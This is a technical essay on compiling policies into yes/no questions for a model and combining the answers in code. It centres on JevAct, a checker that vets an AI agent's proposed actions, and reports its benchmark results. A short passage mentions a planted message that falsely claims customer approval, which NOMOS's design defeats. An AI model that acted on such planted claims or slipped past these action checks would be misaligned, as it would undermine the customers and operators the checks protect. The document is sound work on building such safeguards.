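### A fixed meaning for "yes"

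The formula depends on each question's *polarity*, which is whether a "yes" means that the condition holds. Negative wording makes the polarity uncertain. One question in JevAct is whether the customer has flown "zero" segments of the trip, so "yes" means that they haven't flown. A better question is "Has the customer flown any part of this trip?", with a "not" in the formula.

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) measured how often negative questions cause confusion. Eight models judged short moral stories in six languages, answering both plain questions, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?", and negative ones, such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" The models had to begin with "yes" or "no" and continue the sentence, so the researchers could compare the first word with the rest. The first word contradicted the rest in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies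 to negative ones.

Negative wording hardly changed the models' judgments, since their full sentences still matched what they wrote when they could answer freely. A program that reads only the first word would therefore misread almost a third of the replies to negative questions. This rate is an average across languages with different conventions for answering such questions, so it may differ in any one language. When the models instead picked a letter that stood for a full statement, such as "What Finn did was wrong", negative wording didn't increase the disagreement.

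A smaller problem with plain questions is that models lean towards "no". Huang and colleagues found that models gave a judgment such as "wrong" about 22 points less often when the question used that word than when it used the opposite. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) had already reported the same lean, regardless of which position "no" represented. The lean can affect judgments about moral stories more than judgments about booking records. But for a vague condition such as "sufficient contacts", the choice between "Are the contacts sufficient?" and "Are the contacts insufficient?" could decide close cases. A developer should at least use the same wording for everyone.

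JevAct stores, for each question, which answer signals a violation. Rewording the question about flown segments would therefore mean changing that stored answer. The threshold would also have to change, because JevAct counts an answer as "yes" unless Kev gives "no" with near certainty.

### Leaving arithmetic and records to code

"Does the customer have to pay for this bag?" is a bad sub-question because the answer depends on their membership level, their cabin and the number of passengers. It is better to have code look up the allowance and do the arithmetic. JevAct gives the example of a gold member travelling alone in economy, who has three free bags. If they check in two, the number of paid bags should be 0, and code can compare that with the number in the agent's request.

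Models that answer at a glance are good at estimating but not at exact results. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that Jev got 44% of 100 division problems exactly right, but came within one of the right answer in 97%. That is close enough for many purposes, but not for deciding whether someone booked 24 or 25 hours ago. Before JevAct asks Kev whether the customer booked within the last 24 hours, it adds to each date how long ago it was, so Kev only has to read the number.

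Comparisons with a fixed limit are easy to turn into code. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) gives the example of a rule that a car should close any window more than 20% open when the air conditioning goes on. The paper's system turns this rule into code that reads each window's position and closes the window if the value is above 20.

Keeping track of changes is also hard for these models. Yang and colleagues' logs contained up to 16 changes to one person's projects, mixed with entries about other people. Jev answered every question about a single day correctly, but when asked which projects the person belonged to after 16 changes, it was right between 53% and 80% of the time, depending on the log's length. With everyone else's entries removed, Jev got every case right. If the entries carry a customer number, code can filter them before the model reads the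 log.

A model that reasons before answering can do more of this itself. When allowed to reason first, Qwen3.8-27B correctly answered 96% of the questions with more than one change, though on somewhat shorter logs. Even so, there is little reason to use a model to subtract two dates.

*NOMOS* (2026) goes further by leaving all the conditions to code. Each condition is a test on recorded facts, stored with the policy sentence it comes from. The agent's claims never count as recorded facts, so a planted message that falsely reports the customer's approval has no effect. But booking records don't show whether a customer asked to cancel or only asked what cancelling would cost, so a person or a model has to read the conversation to find out.

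### How finely to split

A rule can be split into anything from one broad question to dozens of narrow ones. Weaker answering models seem to need narrower questions. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 decision models on choosing the better of two responses, either with one direct question or by scoring each response on a checklist of about ten questions. On one benchmark, the checklist raised the accuracy of four weaker models by 8 to 17 points. Across all the benchmarks, it produced only one clear gain among the five strongest models.

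Mazza and Levi's results suggest the same. Their system searches for a decomposition that a given answering model can handle, and it produced more questions for weaker models. For one task with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the strongest of the three models, the system produced a single question, which the model answered with 93% accuracy.

More questions can also make a model's judgments worse if they aren't filtered. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose the better of two responses, and it was right 55.6% of the time. When it first wrote its own criteria without seeing any sample responses, its accuracy fell to 42.9%. The researchers then started from criteria that GPT-4o wrote with sample responses in view, split the broad ones, and removed those that were redundant or favored worse responses. The average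 list grew from about seven criteria to 20, and accuracy rose to 73.3%.

An irrelevant question can do more harm in a rule than in these scoring tasks. Subramanian and Shen's team both added up the answers, so one irrelevant question shifts the total only slightly. If a rule's formula joins its questions with "and", a "no" to one irrelevant question makes the whole verdict "no".

Splitting should also go no further than the rule does. "Sufficient contacts" in the jurisdiction rule could be split into "Does the defendant advertise in the state?" and "Does the defendant ship products there?" These questions are easier to answer, but advertising and shipping are only examples of contacts, and the rule requires neither. A formula that required both would reject Dustin, who does repairs in Oregon. A vague condition sometimes has to remain one question, unless a court or the policy's author has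 said what it consists of.

Narrow questions also leave a more useful trace, even if a strong model would answer one broad question just as well.

### Conditions that depend on each other

One of the repaired questions above, "Did the customer agree to those details?", makes sense only if the agent listed some. A "no" could mean that the customer refused or that there was nothing to agree to. The rule fails either way, because it requires both the list and the agreement. But the agent should stop if the customer refused, and ask again if it never listed the details.

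A more serious problem is that two answers can be true of different things. For a defendant from another state, the jurisdiction rule requires that the same contacts be sufficient and give rise to the claim. Two separate questions establish only that some contacts are sufficient and that the claim arose from something, which is weaker. In Dustin's case, the yes to B was about the repair jobs and the yes to C was about the crash.

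The simplest remedy is to name the thing in every question that concerns it. JevAct's questions contain a blank for the reservation number, which code fills in from the agent's proposed action, so they all refer to the same booking. If there is no number to insert, a program can have the model list the defendant's contacts, then ask both questions about each contact and check whether any contact gets two yeses. Mazza and Levi's programs can repeat questions like this, and can also ask a question only if an earlier answer makes it relevant.

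These remedies complicate the decomposition by making some questions depend on earlier answers. The program can't ask all the questions at once, and if the model leaves a contact off the list, the program never asks about it. Combining the two conditions in one question ("Does the claim arise from contacts that are sufficient?") avoids this, but it breaks the rule of one fact per question, and a "no" doesn't show which condition failed.

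### JevAct's six steps

JevAct applies most of these requirements automatically. It uses Claude Opus 4.6 to do the decomposing, based on the policy and a description of the agent's tools. The first five steps produce checks for actions that change data, such as booking or cancelling a flight. The sixth step covers cases where an agent gives up.

1. **Questions.** For each type of action, Claude writes 12 to 20 yes/no questions. They cover the policy's conditions, whether the details of the action are right, whether the customer wants it, and whether the agent has done what must come first. The prompt describes the answering model as a small reader that can't do arithmetic. The airline policy produced 86 questions for six types of action.
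2. **Boolean rule.** Claude joins the questions for each action into one expression with "and", "or" and "not". It can leave out any that the decision doesn't need.
3. **Code.** Claude writes a Python function for each action that works out dates, amounts and counts from the records. The function may report a violation only if the records make it certain.
4. **Repair.** The developers run the code on actions from earlier conversations and show Claude up to 16 that it flagged. Claude checks each one against the policy and fixes any bugs, without being told which actions were really wrong. On airline tasks that it hadn't seen, this cut false alarms from 11.3% to 1.4% of correct actions.
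5. **Filtering.** Kev answers every question about the logged actions. Real violations are rare, so if a question signals one for more than 10% of the actions of its type, the developers assume that it is a bad question and drop it. This removed 17 of the airline's 86 questions and five of the 75 for a telecoms company.
6. **Checklist for giving up.** Claude lists the problems that the policy covers and what the agent must try for each. Every item has a question about whether the conversation has settled it. The developers drop items that Kev often marks as unfinished in conversations that ended well.

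When the agent proposes an action, the code checks the records and Kev answers the questions. If either finds a violation, JevAct sends the proposal back with an explanation. The agent can revise an action twice, or once if it was giving up. Its next proposal then goes through unchecked, so JevAct can't permanently stop the agent.

### The "or" that went back into the model

The cancellation rule shows how the process can go wrong even when the instructions are right. In step 1, Claude wrote a question for each of the four grounds for cancelling and a summary question on whether at least one applied. Step 2 is meant to join such alternatives, and its prompt tells Claude to use "or", but Claude kept the summary question and left out the other four.

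The final formula joins eight questions only with "and", and one of them is the summary. Kev has to consider four alternatives in a single answer, which is the work the formula was supposed to do. If the answer is no, the trace doesn't show which grounds Kev considered or why they failed.

A prompt for the same policy in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) has the structure that JevAct's formula lacks. It lists the four grounds separately, requires at least one, and then adds a final veto if any flight has already departed. But its insurance question covers only whether an economy passenger bought insurance and omits the reason for cancelling, so an insured economy passenger who simply changed their mind would pass.

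JevAct's code makes up for some of the damage. The prompt for step 3 gives the example of a booking made 312 hours ago, with no business-class ticket, no insurance and no cancellation by the airline. The records alone rule out all four grounds, so the code can report a violation without asking Kev. The model is mainly needed to judge whether the insurance covers the customer's reason. A better decomposition would ask it only that and leave the other grounds to code.

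Keeping the four questions would probably have caused trouble in step 5, because the filter suits conditions that must all hold, not alternatives. A business-class passenger who booked last month is allowed to cancel, but the answer to the 24-hour question is a confident "no", which the filter counts as a violation. The question would look faulty and might be dropped. JevAct treats a dropped question as a "yes", which would make the whole "or" true for everyone.

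The telecoms checklist had another misplaced "or". Before giving up on a customer who has no mobile data, the agent may have to enable roaming, which matters only if the customer is abroad. Claude's first version of the question counted this item as settled if roaming was on "or the user is not traveling". If nobody had mentioned travel, the item looked settled.

The developers added an instruction not to treat a condition as ruled out just because nobody has discussed it. With this instruction, Claude used a separate item to ask whether the customer is travelling. The developers consider it the most important instruction in the prompt. It applies equally to benefit forms and contracts, where a blank field is easy to mistake for a "no".

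### What the tests found

The developers compared each agent with and without JevAct, using 11 language models in all. Two sets of tests come from *τ²-Bench*: the airline tests are mostly about following policy, and the telecoms tests are about troubleshooting, where agents often give up too soon. A third benchmark tests function calling, which means using software tools correctly over several turns. It has no written policy to compile, so JevAct used two general checks instead. Each agent attempted every task three times. The figures are average percentages across the agents, without and with JevAct.

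| Test | Tasks | Agents | Solved at least once | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 6 | 76.7 → 81.7 | 56.7 → 59.7 |
| Telecoms | 114 | 8 | 75.6 → 91.7 | 39.2 → 56.0 |
| Function calling | 800 | 9 | 50.3 → 50.8 | 38.3 → 41.5 |

In the telecoms tests, all eight agents improved on both measures. The share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved every time rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. In the airline tests, four agents became more reliable and two became less reliable. All nine agents became more reliable at function calling, some only slightly, but that result isn't evidence about decomposing a policy.

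The gain in telecoms was large even though Kev often answered the questions wrongly. The developers replayed 609 moments at which an agent was about to give up. Kev pointed out 319 of the 533 fixes that were still needed, but also 193 of the 245 that weren't needed. An unnecessary troubleshooting step does little harm, so agents may benefit from almost any push to keep trying. The smallest version of Kev was worse than the largest at finding the needed fixes, yet all four agents tested with both had a higher average success rate with the smallest.

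To find out which part of JevAct mattered, the developers tested GPT-4.1 on the airline tasks with different parts switched off. They ran each version only once.

| Checks | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0 |
| Questions only | 57.1 |
| Code only | 68.0 |
| Both | 72.0 |
| Every action flagged once | 50.0 |

Each task is worth two percentage points, so code checks alone led to nine more solved tasks than no checks, and adding the questions led to two more. (The 57.1% fits 28 out of 49 tasks, so one result may be missing.) A difference of two tasks in a single run could easily be chance. Most of the benefit came from code, which is plausible for a policy full of dates, prices and ticket classes.

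The last row is a control in which every action is flagged once, because an agent might improve simply by reconsidering, whether or not the objection is justified. GPT-4.1 did no better with this control than without checks. The result was similar in a larger test with three runs per task, where GPT-4.1 solved 26% of the tasks in all three runs without checks, 28% with every action flagged and 40% with JevAct. But when gpt-oss-120b was the agent, flagging everything raised the figure from 32% to 42%, as much as JevAct did, so the content of the questions made no measurable difference for that agent.

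The telecoms result also depends on which model plays the customer. The main tests used GPT-4.1, but with gpt-oss-120b the gain disappeared, and the share of tasks solved every time changed by −1.8 points (margin of error −7.9 to +4.4). Real customers are unlikely to behave exactly like either model, so the 17-point average gain is weak evidence of what a telecoms company would see.

The developers also labelled 260 airline actions, by hand or from the expected results, and found that 101 of the actions were wrong. Kev's answers flagged 32 of these, along with two of the 159 correct ones. Another 42 wrong actions violated none of the compiled questions, because the questions reflect the policy and the mistakes concerned the customer's request. For example, if an agent cancels the wrong one of a customer's two eligible bookings, the action still meets every condition in the policy. At least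 27 more wrong actions did violate a question, but the gate let them through because Kev's confidence was too low or the filter had dropped the question.

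## Ways to combine the answers

The formulas so far have used only "and", "or" and "not". They work well if every question gets a definite yes or no and every condition either holds or doesn't. In practice, case files have gaps, some of the model's answers are uncertain, and some standards are a matter of degree. Researchers have tried several other ways to combine answers, and each suits some rules better than others.

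### Boolean formulas

A formula that joins yes/no answers with connectives alone is a *Boolean formula*. For a fixed list of questions, it can express any rule that depends only on their answers. One way to write it is to take each combination of answers that should give a yes, join the answers within it with "and", and join the resulting groups with "or". For the jurisdiction rule, this produces five groups, which simplify to "A or (B and C)".

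A Boolean formula for a counting rule can be long. "At least two of these three" becomes "(A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C)". Written the same way, "at least five of these ten" takes 252 groups of five. A Boolean formula also can't cover a list whose length changes from case to case, such as a tenant's late payments, and it can't represent an answer that is missing or only probable.

### Missing facts

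In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene described a logic with a third value for statements whose truth is unknown. Erwin and colleagues call this value "maybe" and use it for questions that the user's account doesn't answer. No is the lowest value, maybe is next, and yes is the highest. "And" takes the lowest value among its parts, and "or" takes the highest. "Not" swaps yes and no and leaves maybe unchanged.

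| P | Q | P and Q | P or Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | maybe | maybe | yes |
| no | maybe | no | maybe |
| maybe | maybe | maybe | maybe |

Combining a "no" and a "maybe" with "and" gives "no", because the missing answer can't change the result. The logic therefore shows which missing answers matter.

The National Insurance rule, for example, is "52 weeks or less and not (employer in the EEA)". If a person works for a Canadian employer and hasn't said how long they have been abroad, the answer to the first question is "maybe" and the answer to the second is "no", which "not" turns into "yes". The formula becomes "maybe and yes", which is "maybe", so the program needs to ask a question. To choose one, it removes every part of the formula that already has a definite value, then searches the rest from the top level down and takes the first question it finds. Here, only the question about 52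 weeks remains.

If nothing is known about a defendant, the same procedure starts with A, because B and C are inside the brackets. If the answer is yes, the case is settled. If it is no, the program asks about B, and if that answer is also no, it skips C. The order depends only on how someone wrote the formula. A benefits office might prefer to start with questions applicants can answer from memory, but it would have to add that rule itself.

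Kleene's logic evaluates each part of a formula separately, so the result can be "maybe" even when the missing fact doesn't affect the verdict. Suppose a rule covers people who are "(resident and over 65) or (not resident and over 65)". For a 70-year-old whose residence is unknown, both halves are "maybe", and so is the result, although the verdict is yes either way. A program can catch this by trying every combination of yes and no for the missing answers and checking whether the verdict changes. Ten missing answers require 1,024 trials, which take a computer almost no time.

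### From a probability to a yes

"Maybe" in this logic means that the answer is missing. When a model finds relevant text but is uncertain what it implies, a probability describes the result better. Decision models such as Kev return this probability directly. With an ordinary language model, a program can compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token.

A Boolean formula needs yes-or-no inputs, so the program must first convert each probability using a *threshold*. For example, a model might check eight proposed actions for violations of a policy. It gives the four real violations probabilities of 0.95, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the four harmless actions 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05. The program flags every action whose probability is at or above the threshold.

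| Threshold | Violations caught | Violations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so the right setting depends on how harmful each error is. Let p be the probability of a violation, M the harm from a miss and F the harm from a false alarm. The average harm is p × M if the action is let through and (1 − p) × F if it is flagged. Flagging is therefore less harmful when p is greater than F / (F + M). For example, if a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.1.

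JevAct's setting is close to the second case, which helps explain why its questions raised few false alarms but missed most of the wrong actions.

The calculation assumes that the probabilities are accurate, so that about 80% of the actions with a probability of 0.8 are violations. If the probabilities are inaccurate, a developer can choose the threshold by testing different values on labelled cases. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, did this at OpenAI with 518 chatbot responses they had labelled by hand.

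A "not" reverses the effect of a threshold. In the refund rule "within 30 days and not opened", lowering the threshold for the first question means more refunds, while lowering it for the second means fewer. A developer who wants to err on the customer's side therefore has to set each question's threshold separately. The developer can also use two thresholds per question, count everything between them as "maybe", and send those cases to a person.

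### The share of "yes" answers

A program can also compute a score instead of a verdict. The simplest score is the share of questions answered "yes", so 15 yeses out of 20 give 0.75. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses this score to grade texts for qualities such as coherence and fluency. People write a few yes/no questions for each quality, then GPT-4o adds variants and filters out bad ones, which leaves 20 to 35 questions.

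Lee and colleagues compared this with G-Eval, a method in which the model reasons about a text and then gives a single rating, for instance from 1 to 5. They used 12 models and SummEval, a collection of article summaries with human ratings. The average correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.40 with G-Eval to 0.48. Agreement between the models rose from 0.19 to 0.48, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Reducing G-Eval's ratings to two values raised its agreement only to 0.28, so having fewer possible answers seems to explain only part of the gain in agreement.

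Agreement between models is useful to anyone who may have to switch models, but it doesn't make the judgments right. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a set of grading criteria made model judges agree more with each other but didn't increase their agreement with people.

*Ask, Don't Judge* (Cho, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) also scores texts by the share of questions answered yes, but a model writes all the questions and answers each one independently. The method matched or beat G-Eval on three datasets and did especially well at checking whether a summary is faithful to its source. G-Eval with GPT-4 still did better at judging whether a summary covers what is relevant. NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, a commentary on the work, suggests that a broad judgment like relevance is hard to divide into separate checks. *Are Checklists Really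 Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) also found that checklists don't always improve a model's evaluations.

For rules, the main problem is that every question counts equally. In one of CheckEval's examples, two people are chatting about a concert so bad that audience members sued the band. A chatbot replies that it has heard this before and thinks it was really cool. The reply gets seven yeses for naturalness and one no, for not staying on topic, so it scores 0.88. The human raters also found it natural, so the score is reasonable. But if staying on topic were required, that one no should be enough to reject the reply, and here it lowers the score by only an eighth.

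Counting every question equally also makes the result depend on how finely someone split the rule. If they split one requirement into three questions and leave another as one, the first requirement counts three times as much, even though nobody decided that it should.

### Weights

Setting a pass mark for the number of yes answers can't express even the jurisdiction rule, because two cases with the same number can have different verdicts. A defendant who lives in the state but has no other connection to it gets one yes, to A, and the verdict is yes. A defendant from elsewhere who has sufficient contacts but faces an unrelated claim also gets one yes, to B, but the verdict is no.

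Giving the questions different weights solves this. For example, a yes to A could be worth 2 points and yeses to B and C 1 point each, with a pass mark of 2.

| Questions answered "yes" | Points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | no |
| Only B, or only C | 1 | no |
| B and C | 2 | yes |
| Only A | 2 | yes |
| A and one other | 3 | yes |
| All three | 4 | yes |

These are the same verdicts that "A or (B and C)" gives. But some ordinary rules have no such weights. Suppose a job is open to anyone with a degree and two references, or a trade certificate and five years' experience. The formula is "(A and B) or (C and D)". Let a, b, c and d be the weights and t the pass mark.

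1. An applicant with only A and B qualifies, so a + b ≥ t.
2. An applicant with only C and D qualifies, so c + d ≥ t.
3. Adding these gives a + b + c + d ≥ 2t.
4. An applicant with only A and C, a degree and a certificate, doesn't qualify, so a + c < t.
5. An applicant with only B and D, references and experience, doesn't qualify either, so b + d < t.
6. Adding these gives a + b + c + d < 2t, which contradicts step 3.

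So no weights work, not even negative ones, as the proof doesn't depend on the weights being positive. A weighted sum fails because each answer adds the same amount whatever the other answers are, whereas a degree counts for this job only if it comes with references.

One remedy is to add inputs that combine answers with "and". With one input for "A and B" and another for "C and D", weights of 1 and a pass mark of 1 are enough.

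Mu and colleagues used a soft version of this remedy to train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests politely without refusing harmless ones. A grader model estimated the probability that each of about 20 simple statements about a response was true, such as that it contains a short apology or that it is judgmental. The program then multiplied probabilities to estimate how well the response fitted a class such as "ideal". If an apology has a probability of 0.9, a refusal 0.9 and a non-judgmental tone 0.8, the product is about 0.65. As with "and", one value near zero brings the product close to zero. However, multiplying treats the statements as independent, and many fairly confident answers can produce a low number.

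The reward was a weighted sum of the statements and classes, added to an existing score for helpfulness. To find the weights, the team generated four responses of different quality for each prompt and adjusted the weights until better responses scored higher than worse ones, ideally by at least one point. Fitting the weights took minutes on a laptop. People then judged the models' responses without knowing which model had produced each one.

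| Training | Responses without unsafe content (%) | Harmless requests not refused (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

F1 combines the first two columns and is high only if both are high. Training with the rewards avoided most of the needless refusals that came with training on human ratings, although its lead over plain helpfulness training is within the margins of error. The experiment compared ways of training a chatbot, so it isn't evidence that weighted sums are better than formulas. Training needs a graded signal that separates a slightly bad response from a very bad one. But when the team automatically checked whether the finished models refused in the ideal style, it dropped the weights, turned each probability into a yes or a no, and applied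 a fixed definition.

### Learning the weights from examples

If nobody knows how much each question should count, a program can learn the weights from decided cases. In *RLIE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a model proposed up to ten rules for predicting something, such as which of two tweets people will share more. The model then applied each rule to each example and answered +1, −1, or 0 if the rule didn't apply. *Logistic regression*, a standard statistical method, learned a weight for each rule. It added up the weighted answers and a constant, converted the sum to a probability, and predicted yes if the probability was 0.5 or above.

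For example, one rule favored tweets with a personal voice and had a weight of 0.223, while another favored clarity and had a weight of 0.178. If the two rules favor different tweets and the constant is zero, the personal tweet wins narrowly. A rule that doesn't help ends up with a weight of zero, as happened to one about urgency. An answer of 0 adds nothing to the sum, so a missing fact never prevents a verdict, whereas a "maybe" in Kleene's logic can.

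The researchers also tested whether a language model could combine the answers. They gave it the same rules in a prompt, then added the weights, and then the regression's prediction. The figures are average accuracies over the six tasks, in percent.

| Model | Regression | Rules in prompt | Rules and weights | Rules, weights and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.5 | 70.8 | 68.6 | 71.7 |
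| Qwen3-235B | 71.4 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 69.7 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 68.5 |

On average, the weights made all three models worse. In the last column, a model could have matched the regression by copying its prediction, but it sometimes gave a different answer and lost accuracy. This is good evidence for leaving weighted sums to code, but weaker evidence about the sums alone, because the regression also benefited from a separate judgment on each rule, while the prompted models judged and combined everything at once.

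It is less clear whether learned weights are better than equal ones. Lee and colleagues learned weights for CheckEval's questions from a fifth of the SummEval data, and the correlation with human ratings rose for only two of the 12 models. *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (Nguyen and Ghose, 2026) reports better results on SummEval with recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It uses *boosted decision trees*, which add up the results of many small flowcharts, instead of a weighted sum. A flowchart can make the answer about references matter only when the answer about the degree is yes, so trees can express the job rule that no set of weights can.

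Nguyen and Ghose also measured the distance between each score and the human one. If every score is one point too low, the correlation stays the same, but a company that releases a product only if its summaries score at least 4 would reject good products. By this measure, the trees were the most accurate method for all four qualities. For coherence, the plain share of yeses was less accurate than asking the model for a rating. Agreement between models rose from 0.84 to 0.96. Part of that rise could come from scores bunching together, since a program that gave every text the same score would produce perfect agreement, but the better accuracy suggests that the trees did more than bunch the scores.

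### Probabilistic rules

Weights can also apply to whole rules instead of single answers. In a *Markov logic network*, each if-then rule has a weight, and a possible state of the world becomes more probable the more rules it satisfies. To compute the probabilities, a program adds up the weights of the rules each state satisfies, raises e (about 2.718) to that sum, and scales the results so that they add up to 1.

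Suppose a text gives instructions for self-harm and appears in a medical textbook. One rule, with a weight of 2, is that such instructions are unsafe. Another, with a weight of 1, is that textbook material is safe. If the text is unsafe, only the first rule is satisfied, which gives a value of e², or 7.4. If it is safe, only the second is satisfied, which gives a value of e, or 2.7. The probability that the text is unsafe is therefore 7.4 / (7.4 + 2.7), or 73%. The weights resolve the conflict between the rules without the explicit exception that a Boolean formula would need.

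*R²-Guard* (2024) uses this approach to filter unsafe content. Trained models judge which unsafe categories a text falls into, then rules about the categories determine the overall probability that the text is unsafe. A developer can add a category by editing the rules. Many statements produce too many possible states to list, so the system can also use a *probabilistic circuit*, a network of additions and multiplications that reuses calculations across states.

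*ShieldAgent* (2025) applies probabilistic rules to the actions of software agents. It extracts statements about an action, looks up the rules for that kind of action, generates code to check each rule, and uses probabilities only for the final decision.

Probabilistic rules suit a content filter, which has to weigh signals that are often wrong, better than they suit a statute. Laws rarely specify how much one provision weighs against another, so the weights have to come from past cases or a developer's guess. The result is also a probability that needs a threshold, and an official can't easily justify refusing a benefit on the grounds that the applicant was 73% likely to be ineligible.

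### Rule engines and solvers

A rule engine, such as those used by Sadowski and Chudziak and by the company Aethis, adds each conclusion to the known facts and applies its rules again until nothing new follows. The jurisdiction rule becomes two rules. The first says there is jurisdiction if the defendant lives in the state, and the second says there is jurisdiction if some contact is sufficient and the claim arises from that same contact. The second rule uses a variable that can stand for any contact, while a plain formula only has letters that stand for whole sentences. The variable solves the problem from Dustin's case, where B and C were about different things.

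The engine can only work with the facts it is given, and engines differ in how they handle missing facts. Some treat anything they can't derive as false, so an unanswered question can again be mistaken for a "no".

An *SMT solver* takes a set of logical and arithmetic statements and searches for values that make them all true, or proves that there are none. It can add up a plaintiff's claims and compare the total with $75,000, but it is especially useful for questions about all possible cases at once. For example, a developer can ask whether "A or (B and C)" ever differs from "(A or B) and C". The solver would return a case where they differ, such as yes to A and no to B and C. If it proves that no such case exists for two formulas, they are equivalent. Erwin and colleagues use this kind of equivalence to group the different formulas that a model writes for the same policy.

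### Program code

Ordinary code can do everything the methods above can, and more. According to Mazza and Levi, who compile policies into Python, counts, weighted rules, probabilistic circuits and solver encodings can't choose the next question based on an earlier answer, count things that a program has first picked out of the text, or repeat a check on parts of the text that the program selects as it runs.

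The following program does two of these three things for the jurisdiction rule. The function `ask` sends a question to the model, and `list_contacts` asks the model to list the defendant's contacts with the state.

```python
def has_jurisdiction(case):
    if ask("Is the defendant's domicile in the state?", case):
        return True
    for contact in list_contacts(case):
        if ask("Is this contact sufficient?", case, contact):
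            if ask("Does the claim arise from it?", case, contact):
                return True
    return False
```

The program stops after one question for a resident. For anyone else, it checks where the claim arose only if a contact is sufficient. A policy that allows three warnings before a ban would need only a counter in the loop.

The program could reverse the verdict in Dustin's case, even though it looks like a more careful version of "A or (B and C)". His repair jobs in Oregon may be sufficient, but the crash arguably didn't arise from them. It arose from his drive through the state, and one drive may not be sufficient. The program would then return "no". It would also reject a case in which several minor contacts are sufficient only together, although the rule uses the plural "contacts". Whoever wrote the loop made a legal decision, perhaps without noticing, and a lawyer checking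 the code could easily overlook it.

### Checking a formula and checking code

A formula with three yes-or-no questions has eight combinations of answers, which a person can check by hand. A formula with 20 has about a million, which a computer can still check, and solvers can often handle far more. A developer can therefore prove that no combination of answers leads to approving a minor, or that a revised formula gives the same verdicts as the old one.

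No such method exists for programs in general. Computer scientists proved in the 1930s that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever finish, so none can always tell whether two programs give the same results. Policy programs are much simpler than this worst case. A program that has no loops and asks only yes/no questions is equivalent to a Boolean formula, and a developer can check it as one. Loops over a list of known maximum length are also manageable. Checking gets harder when the number of questions depends on what a model finds in the text, as with `list_contacts`.

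Mazza and Levi accept this drawback. They test their programs against a strong model that reads the policy, and they acknowledge that this gives up formal guarantees in exchange for covering policies that no solver accepts. Those guarantees are also limited, because a solver can prove that two formulas are equivalent but not that either one matches the English text of the rule. A reader still has to check that, and a short formula is much easier to compare with a statute than a page of Python.

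For most rules, it therefore makes sense to keep the conditions in a Boolean formula and use code only for what the formula can't do, such as adding amounts or going through a list. This keeps the part that most needs a lawyer's approval in the form a lawyer can read most easily.

### Standards that are a matter of degree

Scores are a poor fit for rules with strict requirements, but some standards have no such requirements. A summary can be coherent despite one awkward transition, and no single test decides whether an essay is well argued. A formula that joined 25 questions about coherence with "and" would reject almost every summary, while one that used "or" would accept almost all of them. Law has such standards too. Under US copyright law, for example, courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing four factors, none of which is decisive alone.

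These standards are also hard to check with code. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, a model split the grading criteria for three collections of texts into 75 smaller ones and found none that code alone could check.

Nguyen and Ghose call a long list of small questions an "error buffer", because a model that misreads one question is unlikely to misread all the related ones. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions, found that evaluators' scores correlated at 0.52 when calculated as the share of checklist items met, and at 0.29 when the evaluators gave rubric scores.

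A score is harder to explain to the person it affects. An applicant who scores 0.68 against a pass mark of 0.70 could dispute almost any answer. With equal or fixed weights, the applicant can at least see how much each answer contributed. With boosted trees, a question's effect depends on the other answers, so Nguyen and Ghose use a separate method, SHAP, to calculate how much each answer affected the result.

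Many rules mix strict conditions with matters of degree, and a formula for such a rule can include a score. Whether a defendant lives in Oregon is a yes-or-no question, but whether the defendant's contacts with Oregon are sufficient depends on how many there are, how regular they are and how much business they involve. A program could score the contacts on factors like these, count B (sufficient contacts) as a yes if the score is above a threshold, and leave the formula "A or (B and C)" unchanged. A high score on contacts would then never make up for a claim unrelated to them.

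## How wrong answers pass through the formula

Code combines the answers without mistakes, but it doesn't detect wrong ones. Suppose that only the answers can be wrong, not the questions or the formula, and that mistakes are independent, meaning a mistake on one question makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely. The chance of a right verdict is then easy to calculate, and it varies a lot from case to case even when the model is equally accurate on every question.

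### Three answers at 90%

Suppose a model answers each question in the jurisdiction formula, "A or (B and C)", correctly 90% of the time. In a case like Dustin's in Oregon, A is false and B and C are true, so the right verdict is yes.

1. The model correctly answers no to A with probability 0.9.
2. It answers yes to both B and C with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it gets at least one of them wrong with probability 0.19.
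3. The verdict is wrong only if both of these things happen, which has probability 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.171. It is right with probability 0.829.

If all three conditions hold, the verdict is wrong only if the model makes a mistake on A and at least one mistake on B and C. This has probability 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.019, so the verdict is right with probability 0.981. If only B holds, the right verdict is no. To reach it, the model must answer no to A, which has probability 0.9, and must not answer yes to both B and C. It answers yes to both with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the verdict is right with probability 0.9 × 0.91 = 0.819.

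| Conditions that hold | Right verdict | Chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 0.891 |
| Only B, or only C | no | 0.819 |
| B and C | yes | 0.829 |
| Only A | yes | 0.901 |
| A and one other | yes | 0.909 |
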